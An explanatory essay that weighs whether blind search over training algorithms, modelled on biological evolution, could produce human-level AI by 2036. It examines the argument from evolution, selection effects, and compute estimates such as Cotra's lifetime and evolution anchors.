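# Can blind search over training algorithms produce human-level AI within a decade?

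## What the question means

Blind search over training algorithms is a proposed way of building human-level artificial intelligence. Computers would try a very large number of training procedures, score the resulting AI systems, then keep and vary the best procedures. Nobody would need to know why the good ones worked. The precedent is biological evolution, which produced the human brain without anyone understanding how. Some forecasters conclude that enough computing power, used the same way, would produce a machine equivalent, so the arrival of human-level AI depends mainly on when that much computing becomes affordable. The decade in question runs from December 2026 to the end of 2036.

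### Training algorithms and trained models

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, combines the brightness of each pixel with a long list of numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. The weights are random at first, so the answers are worthless. A second procedure then compares the program's answers with the labels on a set of photographs and adjusts the weights slightly after each comparison. The trained model is the final weights together with the instructions for applying them. The training algorithm is the procedure that produces this model from the photographs. It includes the architecture (how the program combines pixels and weights), the learning rule (how each weight changes after a mistake) and the objective (what counts as a mistake).

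*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represents each training algorithm as three short pieces of code. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict turns an image into an answer, and Learn uses the correct label to change the memory. Only Predict runs in the final test.

Now suppose that nobody knows a good learning rule for the cat-and-dog program. One could write down thousands of rules, train a fresh classifier with each, and keep the rule whose classifier makes the fewest mistakes on photographs it has not met before. Choosing among the rules is the outer search. What each rule does to the weights during training is inner learning. The count of mistakes is the selection score, the measurement by which a search decides which candidates to keep. In a survey of the field, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, set this out as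 one optimisation nested inside another. Slightly simplified, with ω for the training algorithm and θ for the weights:

best ω = the ω that minimises L_outer(θ(ω)), where θ(ω) = the θ that minimises L_inner(θ, ω)

L_inner is the error during training, and L_outer is the error on held-out data. ω stays fixed during inner learning. Scoring each ω requires a complete training run, so the total compute for the search is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to train each one.

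The philosopher David Chalmers ran a very small search of this kind in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990). His networks took patterns of two to seven inputs, like pictures a few pixels in size, and answered yes or no. A learning rule computed the change in a weight from four quantities: the input, the network's output, the correct answer and the weight's present value. It added up those four and their six pairwise products, each with its own coefficient, and multiplied the sum by a scale factor. Each rule was written as 35 bits, so there were about 34 billion possible strings. Chalmers began with 40 random strings and used each rule to train new networks on about 20 tasks. Rules with higher scores left more copies, pairs of copies exchanged stretches of bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. After 1,000 generations, the best rules averaged about 92 on a scale where 50 is chance.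 Perhaps one run in five produced the delta rule, a standard textbook method that moves each weight in proportion to its input and to the error.

Chalmers also varied the number of tasks used to select the learning rules. With a single task, the winning rules scored about 90% on that task but 53% on new ones, barely better than guessing. With around ten tasks, the gap nearly closed. So even in this toy setting, finding a general learning rule required selecting for performance across a range of tasks.

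### Degrees of guidance

Blind search means trying candidate training algorithms and keeping those that score well, without using any understanding of why they work to choose the next one. In guided search, people or AI systems use knowledge to choose what to try next. Actual methods lie on a scale from blind to guided.

| Kind of search | What determines the next candidate | Class |
|---|---|---|
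| Random sampling | Chance alone | Blind |
| Mutation with selection | Chance alterations to candidates that scored well | Blind |
| Gradient-based tuning of a learning rule | A calculation of which small changes would raise the score | Blind, with a reservation |
| Researchers' trial and error | Experience, theory and hunches | Guided |
| Search steered by a language model | Proposals from a model trained on human text and code | Guided |

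Real and colleagues ran both of the searches in the first two rows. Their random sampling chose every instruction by chance and picked out the best program at the end. Their evolutionary search drew a few programs from a population, copied the best of them, made one random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population. Past scores influence later tries in the evolutionary search, but no part of it represents why a program got its score.

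It is harder to decide whether a search that uses gradients is blind. Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, searched for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their rule was itself a neural network that started out random. Many agents trained with it, and the researchers then used gradients to calculate how to adjust the rule's numbers so that the agents would do better. This search counts as blind here because nobody had to know what the rule was doing. However, a gradient gives a direction for every number at once, while testing a mutation shows only whether that change helped, so an estimate of effort taken from evolution might overstate what a gradient method needs. Even so, it would be odd to draw the line between mutations and gradients, because a common method called evolution strategies combines them. As Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025)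 explain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, it changes a network's numbers at random and averages the resulting scores into an estimated gradient.

Search with a language model counts as guided, even when it is described in evolutionary terms, because the model brings prior knowledge to its proposals. Goldie and colleagues note that searches in which a language model writes the proposals typically evaluate tens of candidates, whereas a random-mutation search for Lion, a rule for updating weights, evaluated 30,000 in a single run, even though it started from human designs. In their own comparison, the model needed a good existing algorithm to start from. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) also treats a language model's "mutations" as quite different from random ones. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that repeated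 rewriting by a model pulls programs towards forms that were common in its training data. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a search for new reinforcement-learning rules barred the model from using several standard mechanisms, a precaution that would make little sense for a mutation operator with no prior knowledge.

Even when a search moves blindly from one candidate to the next, people still decide what can be a candidate, and the search may owe much of its success to that decision. Chalmers admitted it was no coincidence that his coding could express the delta rule. Real and colleagues tried harder to keep their own knowledge out, using 65 basic mathematical operations and no ready-made derivatives, but their programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches of examples.

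### Two borderline cases

Suppose an engineer has a computer try a thousand combinations of learning rate and number of layers for a training algorithm that people designed. This is blind search, but it covers too small a part of the training algorithm to support the argument from evolution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does describe the outer loop as the tuning of settings such as learning rates and starting weights. But the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argues that such tuning does not parallel evolution, because humans have already done the real design work and can read the result. That seems right. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) similarly separates tuning settings from learning a whole learning algorithm from scratch. By this standard, Chalmers's experiment is closer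 to tuning than it first looks, since he chose the form of the equation and used the search only to set eleven numbers.

The other case is a researcher who swaps one component for another, sees the score rise, keeps the change and cannot say why it helped. Is that blind? A useful test is to replace the researcher with a random number generator that draws from every change the researcher could have made. If the search would go just as well, it was blind. Usually it would go much worse, because the researcher tried three plausible components and ignored millions of absurd edits. Knowledge entered through the choice of what to try, even though no explanation followed. This counts as guided search, if weakly guided. (If the researcher merely works through a fixed list, the steps are blind and the knowledge is in the list.)

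Even if nobody has a theory of intelligence, a search that finds human-level AI could be guided from beginning to end.

### Human-level performance and brain-level learning

Forecasters often conflate two meanings of "human-level". Human-level performance means doing the tasks people do about as well as they do. Brain-level learning means acquiring new skills and ideas from experience about as well as a human brain does. A newborn has brain-level learning but almost no human-level performance.

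The goal of the search is brain-level learning, because that is what evolution found. Skills such as accountancy are not encoded in the genome and have to be learned. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes evolution as the outer loop, which tunes what organisms are disposed to learn, and an individual's learning as the inner loop, which has limited time and data. A successful search would therefore produce something like an infant, which would need further inner-loop learning to reach human-level performance.

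Most measures of AI progress track how well finished systems do tasks. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Length here means the working time a skilled human would need. Time horizons have grown, which is evidence of better performance. It is less clear what this growth implies about learning, since a system may complete a two-hour programming task because its training data contained many similar ones.

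Byrnes describes the missing ability as building an ever-expanding web of knowledge. A person working on a hard question in an unfamiliar field forms new concepts and builds on them in later thinking. He contrasts this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, although he allows that GPT-3 does something like learning as information passes through its layers. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the example doesn't show how far current systems fall short. The two meanings converge if the list of human tasks is long enough to include spending two years mastering a trade that nobody has practised before, because a system cannot do that without brain-level learning.

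### FLOP and orders of magnitude

Estimates of how much computation a search would need use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The amounts of computation vary so widely that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By a rough count, Chalmers's entire search used about 10^10 FLOP, or ten billion.

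Two much larger figures serve as reference points. The lifetime anchor is an estimate of the computation that one human brain does from birth to adulthood. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's derivation, in which 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, makes 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude larger. A machine running at 10^18 FLOP per second would reach the lifetime anchor in twelve days and the evolution anchor in about three million billion years. The choice of anchor therefore matters far more than a factor-of-three error in either estimate.

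### Two routes to a forecast

The first way to make a forecast is to argue that a large enough search must succeed. In *AI-GAs*, which argues for algorithms that generate AI automatically, Clune (2019) calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced intelligence on Earth. He does not claim the same certainty about when it will work. He grants that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, and he leaves open how to capture what made it work with the computing that people will actually have.

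To add "within a decade", a forecaster also has to believe that somebody could pay for the necessary search by 2036 and that it would finish in time. Extra machines help only with candidates that can run in parallel. If each generation takes a day, ten years has room for about 3,650 generations in sequence. The search also needs a selection score that works from the start. In an example Clune borrows, anyone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would get no signal until the descendants were about as clever as a child.

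The second route is to assume that present trends continue. A forecaster fits a curve to some measurement of what AI systems can do and reads off when the curve reaches human level. This requires no estimate of how much computation evolution used, and the improvement may come from any mixture of guided and blind search. A forecaster who says "within a decade" on this basis assumes that the trend will hold for up to ten years and that the measured tasks represent the unmeasured ones. If the forecast is about brain-level learning, those tasks include learning itself.

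Either route could succeed without the other. If guided research produced human-level performance in 2031, the trend forecaster would have been right, but the power of blind search would remain unknown. If the trends stalled in 2028, a large enough search might still succeed, provided somebody could afford to run it.

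## The argument from evolution

The case for blind search rests on three premises:

1. An undirected process, evolution by natural selection, produced human intelligence.
2. Computers can run a process of the same kind.
3. The resources that such a process needs will become available.

If all three premises hold, human-level AI will follow even if nobody gains any new understanding of intelligence. Most defenders of the argument put no date on premise 3.

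Nobody in this debate doubts that humans evolved, but Premise 1 must also include the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. If it did, a similar process would probably fail the next time.

### Versions of the argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, based the argument on two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than building fast enough hardware.

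He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution worked without forethought, so people should be able to get the same result much faster by using their intelligence. That is closer to an argument for guided search than for blind search. His paper presents artificial evolution as only one possible route, alongside machine learning and copying the brain neuron by neuron.

Chalmers knew a critic could say that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, or a history too complex to duplicate. He therefore reworded the premises to specify that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the step from evolution to AI easier to accept, but the first premise now assumes that extraordinary luck wasn't needed, and that assumption still has to be checked.

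Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much of that checking. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) also distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is evidence that creating intelligence is not extremely hard, and engineers then do it by any method they choose. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers run artificial evolution on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did.

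The argument from problem difficulty does not require an estimate of computing power, but it does require a reason, independent of the history of evolution, to think that engineers can match what evolution achieved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough faith in engineers does not need evidence from evolution, because clever engineers might also solve problems that blind search never could. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports blind search, and it depends on how much computing people can afford.

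Clune's 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms is of this second type. He would have computers search for architectures, learning rules and the environments in which the systems learn, although he does not want to repeat natural history.

Shulman gives a version of this argument with a rough date in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). He treats evolution as "something of an upper bound". A massive brute-force search produced intelligence once, so a large enough run of evolutionary algorithms should be able to do it again. He then argues from how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Since the early 1950s, the computation researchers use for machine learning systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude. A little more than half of those orders of magnitude came by 2010, and the rest came afterwards.

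Suppose human-level AI requires an amount of computation somewhere between what people already use and what a slightly streamlined evolution would take. Someone who knows nothing more might spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. Shulman expected the next ten years or so of growth in computation to cover about half of those orders of magnitude, so about half the probability should fall in those years, if human-level AI is possible at all. He expected growth to slow after that because companies cannot keep multiplying the share of the economy they spend on AI.

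Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs use 10^25 FLOP and a streamlined evolution would take 10^35. Growth of five orders of magnitude then covers half the gap and gets half the probability. If evolution would really take 10^60 FLOP, the same growth covers only a seventh of the gap. The argument from inputs is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of how much compute evolution would require.

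The argument also assumes that computation is the input that matters. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, replies that the reasoning is valid only if every necessary input is growing as fast as computation, and he counts original thinking about intelligence among those inputs.

### Was human intelligence a fluke?

People would observe that human intelligence exists even if evolution almost never produced such intelligence, so its existence does not show that evolution produces it fairly readily.

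Suppose life exists on 1,000 planets, and an astronomer starts out thinking it equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of them (Easy) or on just one (Hard). The fact that intelligence evolved on her own planet should not change these odds, because anyone who can ask the question will find the same under either hypothesis. If she treated her planet as a random draw from the thousand, this fact would be certain under Easy and have a 1 in 1,000 chance under Hard, so she would mistakenly favour Easy by 1,000 to 1. Her planet is not a random draw, because under Hard she could never have found herself on one of the 999 planets without astronomers.

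This is an observation selection effect, meaning that observers can see only outcomes compatible with their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an extreme case in which intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Even then, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

The even odds follow from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind (here, all evolved intelligent beings). Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Observers exist on 1,000 times as many planets under Easy as under Hard, so the astronomer's odds are again 1,000 to 1 in favour of Easy, and the argument from evolution seems to hold.

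The principle that provides that safety also has implausible consequences. Shulman and Bostrom work out an extreme case in which someone who accepts it, and has evidence that Hard is a trillion trillion times as probable, should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard is false. If that person gave any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like them, they would have to become certain of it. These results look more like reasons to distrust the principle than discoveries about evolution. Philosophers have not settled which principle is right, and the rest of this section uses self-sampling because it is the tougher test.

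Under self-sampling, the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the observer's own ancestry, and not that it also evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are another example.

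A small calculation shows how strong this evidence is. It starts by assigning a 25% chance to each of four hypotheses about where evolution needed extraordinary luck. These probabilities are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Before | Chance of seeing clever octopuses and crows | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 25% | 80% | 33% |
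| Before the wormlike ancestor | 25% | 80% | 33% |
| Between that ancestor and octopus-level intelligence | 25% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Between octopus-level and human intelligence | 25% | 80% | 33% |

The octopuses nearly rule out one way evolution could have been lucky. This raises the probability that evolution was not lucky only from 25% to 33%, because we would expect to see the same animals if it had been lucky in either of two other ways. Shulman lists essentially these three remaining hypotheses in a set of slides on the subject.

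Some of the luck in evolution before the wormlike ancestor may not matter to a computer search. Shulman told Patel that if the lucky event was the formation of cells, or of brains at all, people can skip it, because they already exist and are choosing to build computers. That seems right for cells but is less clear for brains. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom allow that some equally obscure feature of the ancestral nervous system may have let later brains grow more capable. A blind search would have to find any such feature itself. People could try to copy it from biology, but the search would then be partly guided.

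Patel asked Shulman whether the many clever animals that stopped short of human intelligence point to a hard step between octopus and human, which our ancestors passed by luck. Shulman thought not. The human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's and with a longer childhood in which to learn. Most animals die too soon to benefit from such a childhood. A creature with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months. This explains why other lineages stopped, even if the next step was not hard to design. Humans may also have pre-empted any rivals, since they have occupied the niche and all other hominids are extinct. Still, no second lineage has reached human level, and octopus or crow intelligence may, like that of chess programs, be of a kind that does not scale.

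The timing of evolution provides another check. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares such steps to locks that someone must pick within an hour, when we hear only about the successes. A lock that usually takes a million years will show a time of perhaps 15 minutes in those successes, much like a lock that usually takes ten hours. So the record cannot reveal how hard any one step was, but it does limit how many there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where intelligence arises within the habitable period T, the share where it has arisen by time t is therefore:

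(t/T)^n

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of planets that produce intelligent life would do so as early as Earth did. With 100 hard steps, the share would be about 3 in 10 billion. Earth's history is therefore very unlikely to have included hundreds of lucky breaks, but it could have included a few. Hard steps in this model also tend to lie far apart in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one fell in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Even one might be enough to undermine the argument from evolution. The model also misses some dead ends. If nervous systems evolve quickly everywhere but most are of a type that can never scale, the planets that happened to get the right type would still have an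 ordinary-looking timeline.

A lucky step in evolution does not necessarily defeat the argument, but it increases the computation a blind search would need. If only one evolutionary run in a million gets past the step, the search would need about a million runs on average, which is six orders of magnitude more computation than a single run. If the odds are one in 10^1000, no computer will ever complete the search.

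### Would a simulated evolution get anywhere?

Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that with enough computing power a big artificial evolution would eventually find human-level AI, but he doubts that it would happen soon. If someone tried it, he would expect to see "basically nothing". Life would fail to start, or the creatures would not get far beyond the abilities the programmers had built in. One remedy is to simulate physics in finer detail. Another is to search over many simulated worlds for ones where something interesting happens, which adds a third loop around the outer search and the inner learning. Both remedies need more computation, and finding one that needs less would take what he calls significant conceptual progress.

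Shulman argues that engineers could repeat evolution's search with less computation because evolution was so wasteful. The same fatal mutations keep recurring. Each generation loses nearly everything its parents' brains had learned and starts again from a little DNA, whereas a training run can keep its weights and use gradients to find which changes would help. In the 2012 paper, he and Bostrom add that much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. They also note that selection often worked against intelligence because brains use so much energy, whereas an engineer could select for reasoning from the start.

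Benson-Tilsen worries that a shortcut may save computation by closing off directions the search needed to explore. It is hard to know beforehand which parts of natural evolution were wasteful. Predators that improve along with their prey, for example, keep giving the prey new problems to solve. A designer might remove the predators to save computation, but the prey might then stop getting cleverer.

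In the comments under Benson-Tilsen's post, a reader described evolution as very dumb compared with human designers, and thought that people with modern chips could produce general intelligence orders of magnitude faster. Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was inefficient but objected to calling it "brute force". In his view, evolution draws on many design ideas, held in the genome and in the structure of ecosystems, and searches along many dimensions at once. The reader answered that evolution produced general intelligence without doing any philosophy, so AI researchers might not need much either, but did not claim that a massive evolutionary simulation would be feasible soon.

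Evolution was blind in the sense that matters for premise 1, since no mutation arose because it would help. But a mutation in a modern animal alters a genome that hundreds of millions of years of selection have already organised, so it is a far better guess than a random edit to a random program. (Shulman and Bostrom cite a similar point by the computer scientist Eric Baum.) The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that animal breeders succeed while understanding almost nothing about the insides of their animals. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but replied that breeders choose among variants of something that already works extremely well, while a search from scratch has nothing like that to start with.

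The environment contributed a great deal too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, which gave it an unlimited supply of opponents at its own level. Benson-Tilsen regards competition among living things as a much richer version of this. Chalmers needed a range of tasks in his toy experiment, which also suggests that the environment matters. Evolution also took place in a physically realistic world, while a computer search must spend computation simulating one or use a simpler one. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom think important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years. They think a purpose-built environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably do better than a copy of nature. That may be true, but somebody would have to design that environment or find a way to search for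 it, as Clune proposes.

Benson-Tilsen's other objection is that evolution took many steps that had to happen one after another. More computers would not shorten that sequence. Animals with nervous systems go back roughly 600 million years, which is 600 million generations if a generation lasted a year on average. Fitting them into a decade would leave about half a second to build, train and score every candidate in a generation.

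A search need not take as many generations as evolution did. Most of those generations contributed little or nothing to intelligence, and one gradient step can do what might take mutation and selection thousands of steps. Benson-Tilsen grants that clever shortcuts probably exist, but he counts finding them as conceptual progress too. That is a fair point against anyone who says computing power alone is enough, but the missing knowledge need not be a theory of intelligence. It could be knowledge of how to build a world in which simulated creatures keep improving, which people might acquire by trial and error without learning how the resulting minds work. Nobody has shown how much of this knowledge is needed. In another discussion, a commenter told Benson-Tilsen that learning processes have often created much more structure than the understanding that went into them would suggest. The commenter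 saw no way to put a strong lower limit on how much more powerful a process must be, and Benson-Tilsen replied that no one knows.

### Which premises survive

A weaker version of Premise 1 holds. Evolution produced human intelligence, and it probably did not need hundreds of lucky events to do so, though it may have needed a few.

Premise 2 is true in principle, since a computer can run mutation and selection. But the conclusion also requires the computer's version to keep improving to human level without new ideas about how to set it up, and the history of life cannot establish that it would. The argument supports only the claim that blind search could work without a theory of intelligence if people can build a search that does not stall.

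Premise 3 is a question of quantity, and the doubts about luck and the environment both affect the answer. The evolution anchor of about 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that natural selection acted on whole organisms in their surroundings, so a true upper bound should include bodies and the environment, down to their molecules. The post puts the total at 10^70 calculations, but the factors it lists multiply to about 10^60, which is still 19 orders of magnitude above the anchor. Few people would try to build AI by simulating organisms atom by atom, so this total is a poor guide to how much computation a sensible search would need, but it does show how far the requirement could rise if the shortcuts failed. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding nature's inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25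 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing among those figures.

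## How much computing the search would need

Most attempts to quantify premise 3 start with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Her central date was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as no longer plausible, but people still use her computation estimates.

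Cotra took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and she estimated that amount in several ways. Two of these, the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, count FLOP directly, and she gave them 5% and 10% of the weight in her forecast. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates for training a single very large neural network, with medians from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Those estimates matter less here because they involve no outer search.

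### The lifetime anchor

The brain speed behind the lifetime anchor, 10^15 FLOP per second, is the middle estimate from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Over 30 years it adds up to the 10^24 FLOP mentioned earlier, but Cotra thought AI developers would need more. She multiplied the figure by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and partly because AI models already needed much more data than a person meets in a lifetime. She then gave less probability to the smallest amounts of computing. In 2019, DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and several companies could have afforded at least ten times as much. If that were enough for transformative AI, one of them would probably have built it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in computing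 for AI, gives Cotra's median after these adjustments as about 10^28 FLOP.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same handicap twice, because Carlsmith's figure already describes silicon chips doing a brain's work. By his rough estimate, those chips would draw 200 kilowatts to do what a brain does on 20 watts. He expects the true factor to be well below one, since engineers could program the brain's learning method without simulating neurons. A laptop, for example, multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. This argument is persuasive for engineers who understand the method, but a blind search would keep whatever worked, and the first algorithm it found might be inefficient in the way the simulated calculator is.

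The dispute matters because the search needs this much computing for every candidate it trains in full. The budgets below assume 10^24 FLOP per trial, which favours the search.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra's estimate for evolution, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes in full, has three factors. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. At any moment since then, about 10^21 animals were alive. Each did about 10^4 FLOP per second, her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm. So:

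10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm because nematodes are so numerous. Estimates of their population run from 10^20 to 10^22, so together they perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion human brains perform nearly as much, about 7×10^24, but there were far fewer humans for almost all of history.

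This makes the anchor mostly a count of very small trials. If a worm lives for 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, its whole life takes 10^10 FLOP, about as much as Chalmers's entire experiment with learning rules. The anchor equals 10^31 such lives. Dividing it by the lifetime anchor gives 10^17 human childhoods, but evolution ran far fewer. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, at 30 years each, account for about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total. So the anchor is a poor guide to how many brain-sized trials a search would need.

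### Corrections to the evolution anchor

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections to Cotra's figure, including several by the forecaster Ege Erdil and one by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, and added their own estimate. The table gives the main ones, with one further case for simulated environments.

| Proposed change | Size | Anchor afterwards |
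|---|---|---|
| Simulate one shared environment (Sempere) | Adds 5×10^27 to 4×10^29 FLOP | 10^41 |
| Simulate detailed surroundings for every worm | Adds about 7 orders of magnitude | 10^48 |
| Start from Earth's energy supply (Erdil) | Replaces the estimate | 10^45 |
| Start from energy, at the efficiency of a brain or body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Replaces the estimate | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 |
| Allow for selection effects (Erdil) | Adds 0 to 6 orders of magnitude | 10^41 to 10^47 |
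| Allow for evolution's inefficiency (Hobbhahn) | Downward, by no stated amount | Weight cut from 10% to 3% |

Sempere objected that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution must also simulate the animal's surroundings, just as a Go program must track the board. He did not know how detailed that simulation would have to be. The hardware for the video game Minecraft delivers about 5×10^11 FLOP per second, while a supercomputer built for weather forecasting delivers 6×10^16 and models only the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt got the small additions in the table by assuming that one Minecraft machine, or one older climate computer, ran for a billion years.

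One machine could hardly respond to 10^21 worms, however. A reply to Sempere's post gave the environment more computing, 4×10^24 FLOP per second, which is a little under half as much as the animals' neurons get. That is about 10^12 FLOP per second for each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly a high-end graphics card. This might be enough, and it hardly changes the anchor. Shared among the worms, though, it comes to only a few thousand FLOP per second each. Giving every worm the equivalent of its own graphics card would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP. The reply's writer doubted that the worms mattered so much, and a search could certainly use a smaller population. Still, the total varies by seven orders of magnitude depending on how richly the simulated world must respond to each creature. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could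 produce intelligence and made little headway. They also noticed that any answer would be a guess about what might work, no longer based on what evolution did.

Erdil avoids counting animals. He treats the Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4×10^24 joules a year, supplied by the Sun. A physical law, Landauer's principle, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at a temperature near that of outer space this budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then makes four deductions:

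- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes many erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems fall far short of the Landauer limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- 2 because the Earth is about 100 times warmer than space

These deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which would put the total over a billion years anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Erdil settles on 10^45 FLOP, or 10^36 a year.

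Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation, and get an estimate slightly below Cotra's. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it seems, because converting a brain's energy use into FLOP requires first estimating the brain's FLOP. The energy method also doesn't answer Sempere's objection because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did.

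The correction for selection effects estimates how much more computing the search would need if evolution was lucky on Earth. Erdil used a model by Robin Hanson in which an expanding civilisation arises on only about one planet in 10^20. Rerunning evolution once for each of those 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude. But the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) remarked that running many separate attempts and keeping the best is much less useful than running one attempt for longer. A search could therefore do better than restarting from nothing after every failure, and Erdil puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argues that it might be zero, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, while Hanson's model implies that the last hard step should lie around 300 million years back. That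 argument helps only a search that starts with something like an ape's brain, because a search that starts from scratch would still have to get through any earlier hard steps.

Hobbhahn trusts the anchor less because he thinks evolution is so inefficient that people will find a method that needs less computing. His argument doesn't provide a lower figure. The savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom considered would reduce the anchor to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The search becomes feasible somewhere in that range.

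### What people could afford by 2036

Suppose the largest training run of 2025 used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is already 500 times the lifetime anchor. Suppose also that the largest run grows fivefold every year, which is slightly slower than growth since 2022, when Google's PaLM language model used about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. Eleven more years would bring it to:

5×10^26 × 5^11 ≈ 2×10^34 FLOP

A budget of 2×10^34 FLOP is more than six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. It would cover 20 billion trials the size of the lifetime anchor, while a budget of 10^30 FLOP would cover a million. If each trial needs 10^28 FLOP, as in Cotra's adjusted estimate, the larger budget would cover only two million trials and the smaller one a hundred.

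Better methods would close part of the gap. Cotra assumed that the computation needed under the evolution anchor would halve every two years until it had fallen by about five orders of magnitude. At that rate, it would fall from 10^41 FLOP to about 4×10^38 FLOP by 2036, which is still about four orders of magnitude more than the fivefold trend would provide. Much of the saving would come from researchers designing better methods, which would make the search less blind.

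Prices give a better idea of which budget is realistic. In 2019, a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million. In 2025, a commenter on a later essay by Byrnes estimated that 3×10^23 FLOP, "perhaps roughly human lifetime FLOP", cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. At those rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000 in 2025 and would cost about $100,000 in 2030. If the price kept falling at that pace, it would be about $10,000 in 2036.

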